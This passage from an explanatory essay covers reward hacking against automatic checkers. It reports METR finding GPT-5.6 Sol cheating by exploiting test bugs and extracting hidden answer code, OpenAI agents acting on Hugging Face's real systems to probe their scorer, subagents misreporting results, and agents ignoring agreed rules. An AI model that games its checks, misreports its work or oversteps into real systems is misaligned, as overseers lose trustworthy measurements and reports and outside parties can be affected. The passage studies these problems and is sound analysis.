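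Developers could try to close the gap by using a model as the judge, as SIMA 2's practice loop does. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their reviewer correctly rejected both papers, but they had no good paper for comparison, so they can't say whether it recognizes quality or rejects everything.

### When the model goes after the checker

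A checker can also make the opposite error and accept something that isn't a solution. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

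How METR counts these attempts makes an enormous difference. Suppose a model solves three of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If we throw out the four tasks, it is three out of six, or 50%. The same choice produced three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
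|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. METR also notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

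Training could encourage this behaviour in two ways. When the checker works properly, solving the problem and getting the checker to accept the answer earn the same reward, just as finding the coin and running to the right did in CoinRun. If some checkers have faults, exploiting them earns more than honest work on a hard problem, so the reward as written directly favours the wrong behaviour. METR tested a finished model, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

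More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on its exercises may change in other ways too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, that found strong and consistent emergent misalignment. That study combined training in Anthropic's real coding environments with additional training on synthetic documents.

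*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a milder result from reinforcement learning alone. Its model learned to exploit particular tasks and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar ones, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. The two studies differ in their use of synthetic documents, though the models and tasks may also matter. The result is still a concern for anyone who relies on a checker, because the habit of looking for exploits carried over to new tasks.

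METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI avoids penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning, since doing so could teach it to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that this didn't change any of its conclusions.

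In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their scorer worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour.

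### What human text may already supply

Training with automatic checkers may prepare language models for human-set goals better than the discussion so far suggests because, unlike XLand's agents, they don't start from nothing. They have already been trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain what they want, complain about bad work and argue about what is fair. One could argue that this text supplies most of the unstated knowledge that game-trained agents lacked, and that reinforcement learning only has to teach the model to use it. SIMA 2's ability to connect a ripe tomato with a red house, for example, came from text.

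The research experiment gives this view some support. Nobody told the agents which approaches were promising, yet their first hypotheses resembled the experts' own. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents could have invented an impressive result, but they dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code for checking the rest. Some subagents handling parts of the work misreported results, but the main agent caught these errors before the final draft.

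The same experiment also shows that models can have relevant knowledge and fail to act on it. Many of the papers' central weaknesses appeared in the AI reviews, so a model could evidently recognize them, but the agents writing the papers didn't use that information. The agents also acknowledged rules about exploration time early on and later ignored them.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any comparable model on METR's tasks, which are scored automatically. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave it an open research question, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of making up a positive one. That was only one run, and the research task may have offered fewer chances to cheat. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can have learned roughly what honest work looks like and still cheat when an automatic checker scores its work.
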